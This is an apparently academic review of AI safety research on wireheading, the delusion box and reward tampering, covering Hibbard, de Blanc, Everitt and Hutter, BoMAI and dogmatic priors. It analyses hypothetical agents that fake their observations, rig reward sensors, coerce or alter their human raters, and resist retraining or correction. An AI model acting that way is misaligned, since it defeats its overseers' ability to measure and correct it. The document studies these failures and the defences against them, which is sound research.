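Hibbard got the idea by asking why people don't always delude themselves. He cares whether his dogs are happy. As he writes, they are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He concludes that they are reasonably happy. His evidence is a mental model built from past observations, and he avoids delusions that would make it inaccurate. A film on television distorts what he sees, but he knows films are make-believe, so he doesn't use them to update his model of the real world.

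### The two steps

First, the agent picks the program that best explains its history:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q \in Q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

This agent settles on a single program, whereas the universal agents of the earlier sections keep every surviving one. The program may make random choices, so $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ outputs the observations in the history $h$, given the actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. As in AIXI, the prior $\rho(q)$ favours short programs.

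The chosen program has internal states that the agent can't observe directly. Let $z$ be a possible sequence of these states. The designers define a utility $u_q(h,z)$ for the history and the states together, and the agent averages it over the sequences that might be the real one:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

If a cleaning robot's utility function assigns 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one, and its model gives a 0.9 probability that the floor is clean, the robot's expected utility is 0.9.

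The agent can't apply this formula until it has a model, so Hibbard gives it a training period with a different utility function that makes it learn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests using the knowledge-seeker's function during training.

### A world with a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example is a world of three variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

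("Xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.) With probability 0.01 at each step, $s$ takes the opposite value instead. Between these slips, the world normally repeats a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

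The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and it can't change any of them. But it has a simple delusion box, a switch that lets it choose both of its observations. At every step it also makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

The agent has to discover during training that this variable exists. It sees the pair (1, 0) at steps 1 and 4, but (0, 0) follows the first time and (1, 1) the second. The current pair therefore doesn't determine the next one, so a hidden variable must track the sequence.

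The agent gets more evidence by experimenting with the box. If it overwrites its observations for a few steps and then turns the switch off, it usually finds that the sequence has continued as if nothing had happened. It learns that the box changes its observations but not the world. Hibbard searched 1,458 candidate sets of short rules by computer and found that only the true rules reproduce the sequence. He argues that an agent with enough training is very likely to learn them, though a run of coincidences could still mislead it.

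After training, the description "not observed" matches $r$ in the learned model. Since $r_t = s_{t-1}$, an agent that watched the previous step knows $r$ and always guesses correctly. (The book puts its success rate at 0.99, which therefore seems slightly too low.) If the agent faked the previous observation, it has to calculate $s$ from older ones and is right with probability 0.99. After 100 faked steps in a row, the slips it missed reduce this probability to about 0.66, and in the long run its guesses are no better than chance.

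The agent gains nothing by using the box, because what it displays to itself doesn't change $r$. Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that this agent leaves the box off.

### A world with a visible variable

The second example seems more tempting because utility depends on a variable that the agent can see. The variable $s$ stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent's utility is 1 if its guess at one step equals $s$ at the next step.

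The agent could guess 1 and have the box display a 1, but this would not change what the designers described as "the environment variable that is observed". During training, the agent overwrote its observation for a step or two and found that the old value came back afterwards. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model contains a separate variable $s$, which matches the designers' description.

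If the agent watches, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it scores 0.875 on average, compared with 0.5 if it keeps the box on.

The loss occurs only if the box stays on. The agent needs to see $s$ just once in each group of four steps, immediately after the change. It could fake the other three observations without lowering its score, so at those steps it has no reason to use or avoid the box. Hibbard acknowledges a similar gap for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. He replies that the real universe is random, so no agent can predict it perfectly.

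### What blocks the delusion box

The agent's history includes its own actions, so it can use its model to trace a faked observation back to the box. If a robot has the box show it a picture of a clean floor, the picture is no evidence that the floor is clean, so the robot's estimate doesn't change. Hibbard points out that this is why his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose goal-seeker computes utility from its observations alone.

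Faking observations also lowers the agent's expected score when it needs to see in order to act. Suppose one of two rooms is dirty, each with probability 0.5, and the robot has time to mop only one. If it looks first, it mops the dirty room and scores 1, but if it watches a picture of clean rooms, it has to guess and scores 0.5 on average.

Hibbard's explanation is that agents with model-based utility functions need to "sharpen the probabilities" of the hidden states. This is correct for his two examples, in which the agent scores by guessing a state, but a robot whose utility depends on clean floors gains nothing from certainty itself. Looking at the floor sometimes raises its estimate that the floor is clean and sometimes lowers it, and on average leaves it unchanged. Looking helps only if the robot can then act better, so a robot with a broken mop has no reason to prefer the real floor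 to the picture.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) makes a comparison with drugs. Hibbard writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, from his model of the world, that he would stop caring about his health and his wife. But this is the argument about Gandhi's pill, which concerns changes to an agent's goals rather than faked observations.

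Hibbard presents his two examples as a demonstration, not a proof about a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter later specified more precisely which utility functions give an agent an incentive to delude itself. They divide the state of the world into an inner state and the agent's self-delusion. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no such incentive, but other functions of the state may directly favour delusion. They conclude that computing utility from states "is not a guarantee against wireheading". Hibbard replied privately that his functions differ in spirit from their inner-state functions.

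As with Omohundro's chess robot, the designers have to define utility over the right part of the model, not over the number that arrives at the reward input.

### Finding the right variable

Defining utility in terms of a learned model is difficult because the designers write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. They can't name variables in a program that doesn't exist yet, so they have to describe them. Hibbard suggests descriptions made of text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, which an algorithm would match to structures in the model. One of his examples is a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", for which the algorithm would have to find the structures that represent John Smith and his health.

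A description can fail to match the model. In the first example, "not observed" would match nothing if the model had no hidden variable, and would be ambiguous if it had two. Hibbard says the agent would then fail or keep exploring until it found a match. He accepts that his method can't work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions. He leaves the matching to research on recognizing people and objects.

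Even a successful match may not last, because the agent may replace its model with a better one. De Blanc (2011) studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a few months before Hibbard submitted his paper. An ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its goal may no longer be well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its model may not contain atoms.

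AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to its inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

He proposes a translation, $\phi$, which assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. To find $\phi$, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model replace the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives. Both models should also predict the same observations.

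De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell the two ends apart, but the squares between them look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches produced this translation:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
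| Utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The last row applies the same translation to an agent that wanted to stand on the third square. For that agent, the middle square of the new corridor is worth half as much as the square to its right. The translation doesn't show whether the designers meant this, because "third from the left" and "second from the right" described the same square in the old corridor but describe different squares in the new one.

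De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and takes too much computation for large models.

### When the model is wrong

An agent can also compute the wrong utility because its model is inaccurate. A robot whose model doesn't distinguish a floor from a photograph of one might hang up the photograph and treat the cleaning as finished.

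Hibbard replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways before wireheading becomes the main worry. For example, if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

This is a fair answer for models that are bad in general, since an agent with such a model would be dangerous or useless whatever its goal. It doesn't cover an accurate model with the utility attached to the wrong variable. Suppose the robot's model has one variable for dirt in the room and another for dirt that a person standing up can see. The two always matched during training, and the designers' pictures of clean floors fit both. If the algorithm picks the second variable, the robot may sweep the dirt under the carpet. Its model already includes the exact location of the dirt, so a better model wouldn't change its behaviour.

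### Changing the people who judge

Hibbard's later work tries to connect utility to what people value. In 2001 he had proposed that AI should learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. He calls this "corrupting the reward generator", because the agent changes the source of the reward rather than its own inputs.

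Hibbard proposed this solution in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper he presented at AGI 2012. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he recalls that it won a prize for the conference's best safety paper and was then largely forgotten. He sees the similar ideas in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* as a form of vindication.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a first agent that only observes and learns a model of the world, including the people in it. While it learns, separate agents act. Each talks to just one person, so none learns enough about society to manipulate it. A second agent then uses the finished model to choose actions. It evaluates a possible future by having simulated people explore a rendering of that future and rate it between 0 and 1, then combining their ratings. Hibbard prefers this to asking people to list their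 values, because psychological research suggests that people can't describe them accurately.

The result depends on which version of the people gives the ratings, so Hibbard's utility function has three arguments:

$$u(h_m, h_x, h')$$

The agent learns its model from the history $h_m$. People as they are at the end of $h_x$ then rate the world at the end of $h'$. Suppose a household robot can clean the house or alter the family so that they love dirt:

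| Plan | Rating by the family as they are now | Rating by the family as they will be |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the house | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alter the family | 0.1 | 1 |

The robot alters the family if the future family gives the ratings ($h_x = h'$), but cleans the house if the present family does ($h_x = h_m$). Hibbard chooses the present family's ratings. He also fixes the list of people whose ratings count, so the agent can't gain by creating new people who are easy to please.

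A permanent choice of $h_m$ would tie the agent to one generation's values. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and has the agent adopt people's current values at regular intervals. But the agent would do better by its present utility function if it prevented these updates. Armstrong calls this problem motivated value selection. Hibbard calls it an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, a broader term that also covers updates to the agent's model of the world.

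### Agents that predict their own scores

Hibbard's answer to the inconsistency uses a design he had introduced for another purpose. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), he considered agents that can add to their limited computing resources. Such an agent can't judge the benefit of a faster computer by calculating what it would do with one, because it would need the faster computer to do the calculation. It can instead learn from experience how its success depends on its resources. In chess, for example, a program's rating rises fairly predictably with the number of moves it looks ahead, so its designers can estimate how good a faster version will be before they build it.

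The self-modelling agent gives each past action $i$ a score, based on the utility of the histories that followed it up to the present step $t$:

$$\text{score}_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The denominator compensates for the future steps that the sum leaves out. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a utility of 0.6 at each of three steps, the sum is 1.626 and the denominator is 0.271, so the score is 6, the same as for an endless series of 0.6s. The agent adds the scores to its history as if they were observations and infers a program that predicts them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without ever simulating its own later choices.

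*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) includes human values by having the people who were alive just before each action rate what followed it. The agent learns to predict these ratings as they change with people's values. The changes therefore become part of what the agent learns to value, which removes its reason to block them. But according to Hibbard, this also gives the agent a new incentive to alter people.

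Hibbard therefore adds a test. Let $\delta(n)$ be the rating people at a later step $n$ give to the events after an action, minus the rating people just before the action give to the same events. A positive difference may mean that the action made people easier to please. In the strictest version, the action scores 0 if $\delta(n)$ is positive at any later step. Of two weaker versions, one uses the average difference and the other gives later differences more weight. If the differences at three successive steps are −0.3, 0 and +0.2, the action passes the version that uses the average and fails the other two.

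The test doesn't distinguish corruption from education. If a child rates a future with piano lessons at 0.4 before the lessons and 0.7 after learning to play, the difference is +0.3, and under the strictest version the lessons score 0. This is awkward for Hibbard, who says in his book that advanced AI will probably give people a better education and expects their values to change as a result. The test also counts changes in people's values that the action didn't cause.

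Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the test will prevent corruption, and expects safety to rest on "statistical confidence levels". The test gives some past actions a score of 0, and the agent has to generalize from these to actions it hasn't tried. If the agent has never altered anyone, its history contains no scores of 0 to learn from.

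## How reinforcement learning theory took up the problem

Dewey's and Hibbard's designs each require a function that is hard to write. Dewey's has to specify what counts as evidence about values, and Hibbard's has to describe part of a model that doesn't exist yet. A reinforcement learner needs neither function, because a person can train it just by rewarding good results. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this simple form of control while removing the agent's reason to tamper with the reward. In their design, *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function.

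### Reward as evidence about utility

The agent takes one action and receives one reward. The model has five parts:

- The state $s$ describes the whole world, including the agent's sensors.
- The true utility function $u^*$ assigns a value to every state. The agent doesn't know this function.
- The inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$ is the reward that a person or a judge gives after looking at the state.
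- The delusion function $d_s$ is the part of the state that describes what the agent's sensors do to the inner reward.
- The observed reward $r = d_s(\check r)$ is the number that reaches the agent.

In chess, the judge might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If nobody has touched the sensors, $d_s$ leaves the reward as it is. If the agent has rigged them to always report a win, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1.

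The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. The second, $C$, concerns values, and $C(u)$ is the agent's credence that $u$ is the true utility function. From $C$, the agent can also work out how likely each reward would be if the sensors were intact:

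$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r} C(u)$$

When the agent observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that gives $s$ a different value and rescales the credences of the rest, which gives $C(u \mid s,r)$. After this update, the agent expects the state to have the utility

$$\bar u(s,r) = \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

The value of an action is the average of $\bar u$ over the states and rewards that might follow:

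$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\,\bar u(s,r)$$

This doesn't yet prevent wireheading. After a reward of $r$, the only utility functions left are those that give the state a value of $r$, so $\bar u$ is also $r$. The agent therefore expects exactly as much utility as reward, and Everitt and Hutter prove that it makes the same choices as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

### The consistency condition

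Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions. An action is *consistency preserving* if, for every state $s$ that it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The agent must be as uncertain about the reward it will observe as its beliefs about values imply. Suppose a chess program doesn't know whether a position is good or bad, but is certain that it will observe a reward of 1 there. It must then expect its sensors to report 1 whether the position is good or bad. The condition rules out any action that leads to such a state.

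The designers need to be able to query the agent's probabilities, but they don't need to list the actions that count as wireheading or find the variable inside a neural network that represents the sensors. They also need $B$ and $C$ to agree in every state where the sensors are intact, which Everitt and Hutter assume.

They then prove that the value of every permitted action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\,u(s)$$

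The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. If rewards arrive with the probabilities $C(r \mid s)$, the agent's credence in each utility function stays the same on average, so the agent can't plan to bias the evidence in its favor. This is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, a person learns that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

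### Losing a game on purpose

One of their examples has two possible outcomes, a neutral position and a lost game. The agent considers two utility functions:

| | Credence | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true function) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can bring about either outcome, and it can also rig its sensors to report 1. Without the consistency condition, it compares three plans:

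- If it keeps the position neutral and leaves the sensors alone, it expects a utility of 0.
- If it loses and leaves the sensors alone, it expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.
- If it loses and rigs the sensors, it is certain to observe a reward of 1. Only $u_2$ gives a lost game a value of 1, so the agent will become certain that $u_2$ is right. It values this plan at 1.

It therefore loses on purpose and rigs its sensors, although the true utility of a lost game is −1.

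The consistency condition rules this plan out. In the lost game with rigged sensors, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3. With intact sensors, both assign it 1/3, so the condition still allows the agent to lose without rigging them. But losing is now worth −1/3, so the agent keeps the position neutral.

The example also shows a small exception to the equivalence with reinforcement learning. If the unrestricted agent rigged its sensors in the neutral position, it would observe a reward of 1 that neither utility function allows, and the formula for updating its credences would divide by zero. Everitt and Hutter value this plan at 0, whereas a reinforcement learner would value it at 1, the same as rigging the sensors in a lost game. The value learner also has to lose the game, because a fake reward of 1 is evidence for $u_2$ only in a lost game.

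Some tampering can pass the test. Everitt and Hutter mention sensors that always report 0 and sensors that swap 1 and −1, but by their own definition these pass only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. In a lost game, for example, swapped sensors would report 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Their mistake doesn't change the agent's choice.

### The experiment and its limits

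Everitt and Hutter also tested the design on a toy model with 20 states, each pairing one of five inner states with one of four delusion functions. One function left the reward unchanged, one reversed its sign, one always returned −3 and one always returned 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agent could choose which state to enter.

The reinforcement learner always chose a state with the reward stuck at 3. The value learner first had to work out $C$ from $B$, using two states that the experimenters guaranteed to be free of delusion. One state would not have been enough, because each provides at most seven equations, one per possible reward, for ten unknown credences. The value learner recovered $C$ to high precision and chose only permitted actions. Under most settings, every permitted action led to a state with intact sensors.

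The experiment shows that a program with accurate beliefs can apply the condition. The experimenters gave the program the exact effect of each delusion function, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn such beliefs.

The condition is also strict, since it has to hold in every state an action might lead to. If every action a cleaning robot took carried a one-in-a-million chance of dust blocking its reward sensor, none would meet the condition. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action meets it, and ask whether holding on average would be enough. They also leave open how to extend the theorem from one action to a sequence.

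Another problem is that one candidate utility function might assign each state the reward the agent observes there. This function directly favours delusion, and because it fits every observed reward, none can count against it. The designers would have to rely on giving it a low enough prior credence.

### Corruption that the learner can't see

The value learner can apply the consistency condition only if it can predict what its sensors will do in each state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that lack this knowledge. They extended the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They gave each state a corruption function that turns its true reward into the reward the agent observes. The agent knows which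 state it is in, but not whether the reward there is corrupt.

In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The same model covers software bugs, mistaken supervisors and deliberate wireheading.

They measure an agent by its *regret*, the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that if any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen:

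| | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, no corruption | 1 | 0.6 |
| World 2, both rewards corrupt | 0 | 0.4 |

The robot's observations are the same in both worlds. Staying in the shower loses it 0.4 per step in world 2, and staying in the kitchen loses it 0.4 per step in world 1. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.2 per step in either world, the best it can guarantee. The proof generalizes this by pairing each world with one in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption hides the difference.

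Everitt and colleagues then limited the corruption to a few states and made the environment easy, with many good states and no traps. Even then, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, as in value reinforcement learning, can do almost as badly as possible. If 100 states might be corrupt and at most two are, its long-run regret can reach 0.99 per step. The agent can't tell where its evidence is corrupt, so it settles on the state that looks best given that evidence, which in the worst case is a corrupt one.

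### Richer feedback

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the reward for the shower only while it is there, where the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

Suppose at most one room corrupts the reports a robot receives about reward. In the shower, the robot receives a report that showering is worth 1, but in the kitchen and the hall, it receives reports that showering is worth 0. At most one of the three reports can be wrong, so the true reward is 0. In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by taking a majority vote of reports from more than $2q$ states. A single report from a state known not to be corrupt is also enough. If every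 state meets one of these conditions, the agent that maximizes expected true reward has a regret per step that falls to zero.

This works when the error depends on where the agent is, as with a broken sensor. If the people in every room were wrong about showers, the majority would be wrong too.

Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations in a laboratory and stories about human values are promising sources of feedback. They are less optimistic about *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers what a person wants from the person's actions. Those actions mostly give evidence about states within easy reach, so there may be too few reports to outweigh the corrupt ones.

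An agent without richer feedback can protect itself somewhat by optimizing less. A *quantilizing* agent explores every state and picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If only 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

The test used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Each agent completed 100 runs of a million steps. With four goal tiles, Q-learning (the algorithm from Armstrong's parent experiment) averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of less than 0.01. The quantilizing agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold.

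With only one goal tile, the quantilizing agent should choose it half the time and average 0.45. The measured averages were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, although all three thresholds select the same two tiles. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The model also leaves out an important feature of the delusion box, which lets Ring and Orseau's agent rewrite everything it observes. In the model, the agent always knows its state and can't change the corruption functions. Everitt and colleagues list removing each of these restrictions as an open problem.

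### Judging plans by the current reward function

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses causal graphs to find the places where an agent could interfere with its goal. It considers a reward from a program, a reward from a person, and a reward function that the agent learns from a person's feedback. When a person gives the reward, securing the reward channel is not enough. In the paper's example, a household robot that cannot tamper with the channel instead takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward.

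An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts the rewards it will receive, including any from a reward function it has altered. When a program computes the reward, an agent can instead predict what will happen and score it with its current reward function.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a broader theory, which was their replacement for the 2018 report and appeared in its final form in 2021. They call the method *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function, and suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to use it, in the Gödel machine. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at step $t$, an agent choosing at step $k$ replaces the first sum with the second:

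$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

$S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $m$ is the final step. Only the settings at step $k$ appear in the second sum, and the agent's next action comes too late to change them.

Everitt and colleagues analyze such designs with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee the incentive, because the effect along it might be zero.

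### Rocks and diamonds

Their main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can flip the sign of either number by stepping on a tile. If it passes the user, the user corrects both numbers.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, all within reach:

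| Agent | What it does | Final observed reward per step | By the designers' intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes to it | Passes the user, who corrects it, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

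The agent in the second row is the realistic agent from the 2016 work on self-modification, and it protects its reward function for the same reason. The agent in the third row, like the ignorant agent in that work, plans as if its current function would guide all its future actions. This was a defect in the 2016 work, but it is useful here because it leaves the agent with no reason to resist correction. The agent doesn't seek correction either, so the result depends on its route leading past the user. It also would not protect its reward function from an accident or a hacker.

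These conclusions hold only if the reward function affects the world through the agent's actions alone. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this condition. An agent might also change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

### Tampering with the inputs

Current-RF optimization doesn't solve the delusion box problem, because the current reward function can also give high reward for fake observations. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. An ordinary reinforcement learner covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

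Everitt and colleagues describe two solutions, which correspond to Dewey's and Hibbard's proposals. The first computes reward from the whole history, including the agent's actions. They use a construction like the one in Dewey's draft to show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour reliably completes the task. This result has little practical use, because designers who knew the rule could program it directly.

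The second computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Fake diamonds then earn nothing, as in Hibbard's examples, because the agent knows it made them. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and retraining can change how the agent stores them. For example, the numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the diamond is probably in the goal area before retraining and probably outside it afterwards. An agent may try to prevent retraining because of this change, unless it ignores the change when planning.

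Faking observations also costs the agent information, unless it and the reward function have separate cameras.

### From universal agents to finite models

The later models make the problem much easier to study because their environments are finite. An agent can visit every state, which allowed Everitt and colleagues to prove in 2017 that decoupled feedback lets it learn the true reward. The environments are also small enough to program. Everitt and colleagues trained agents in the 2017 study, and code for the grid with rocks and diamonds is public. However, the results in the table above come from reasoning about optimal agents, not from training them.

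| Idea of 2011–2012 | Later version |
|---|---|
| Delusion box | A delusion function that acts on the reward, or tampering with the reward function's inputs |
| An agent that rewrites its own code | Tampering with the reward function |
| Dewey's observation-utility maximizer | Reward computed from the whole history |
| Dewey's value learner | Value reinforcement learning |
| Hibbard's model-based utility function | Reward computed from the agent's beliefs |
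| Mortal agents and the survival agent | None in these finite models |
| Memory that the environment can alter | None in these finite models |
| An agent computed by its environment | None in these finite models |

The 2018 report could still represent damage to the agent's code, because its graphs let the state of the world change the agent's whole policy. The 2019 theory covers only changes to the reward function and to the model the agent uses for prediction. It assumes that the agent can always choose its actions freely and that its action and observation channels stay well defined. The theory can therefore describe a cleaning robot whose original reward function has been replaced, but not one whose planner or memory has been damaged by a puddle.

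## What the results assume, and whether built systems meet the assumptions

The claim that a reinforcement learner will use the delusion box depends on four premises:

- The agent chooses its actions to maximize the reward it will observe.
- It has learned that it can tamper with that reward.
- Tampering costs it little.
- Its prior doesn't keep it from trying.

AIXI maximizes observed reward by definition. Whether it meets the other premises depends on its environment and prior. A trained neural network might not meet any of them.

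### Finding the box and paying for it

Ring and Orseau think any real-world agent will probably have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs. But the agent also has to know about this control, and an unused delusion box does not affect its observations. A system trained on human writing starts with a lot of indirect evidence, because the text may describe sensors, reward signals and even delusion boxes.

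In the 2011 model, using the box takes no time, and an immortal agent loses nothing by using it. For a real robot, whether tampering brings more reward depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose tampering takes ten steps, during which the robot gets no reward, and then yields a reward of 1 per step, while cleaning yields 0.6 per step. A robot that plans 20 steps ahead gets 10 from tampering and 12 from cleaning, so it cleans. A robot that plans 100 steps ahead gets 90 from tampering and 60 from cleaning, so it tampers. The two plans yield the same reward at 25 steps.

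*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* uses a short horizon as a safety measure. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types in replies and rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time BoMAI can affect the outside world, it has received all the rewards it is maximizing, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

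BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the probability of such episodes falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that the candidates BoMAI considers include the true environment and the mentor's real policy. The safety result, that BoMAI is "probably" unambitious in the long run, needs a further assumption.

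BoMAI can still influence the operator, who is in the sealed room with it. If the agent could persuade the operator to enter a reward of 1 for bad work, it would gain by doing so within the episode. Hutter's 2003 worry about agents that manipulate their teachers therefore still applies, though this agent can reach only one teacher, the operator.

### A prior that forbids tampering, and one that demands it

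AIXI's prior favours short programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, a result known as an invariance theorem.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such theorem. It constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "clean the floor and leave the delusion box alone".

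Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal prior. Leike and Hutter add an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small number $\varepsilon$. Values here are averages between 0 and 1, with later rewards discounted.

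If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then after rescaling the agent gives $\nu$ a credence of about 0.91 and $\xi$ about 0.09. It expects at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 from using the delusion box and 0.6 from continuing to clean, so it keeps cleaning. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions for an agent that cleans, nothing it sees will ever change these credences.

In general, the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so, so it deviates only when it has little to lose.

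The same construction can produce the opposite behaviour. Let $\pi$ be the policy of faking the reward at every step. A different dogmatic prior then makes the agent follow $\pi$ from the start, without any evidence that a box exists, as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from $\pi$. Whether AIXI would wirehead therefore depends on its prior.

A dogmatic prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including those with a harmless, working delusion box, but it can still keep an agent from ever taking an action by making the first attempt look too dangerous. It can do this without making other environments much harder to describe. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, programs written for the original machine become only about 4 bits longer.

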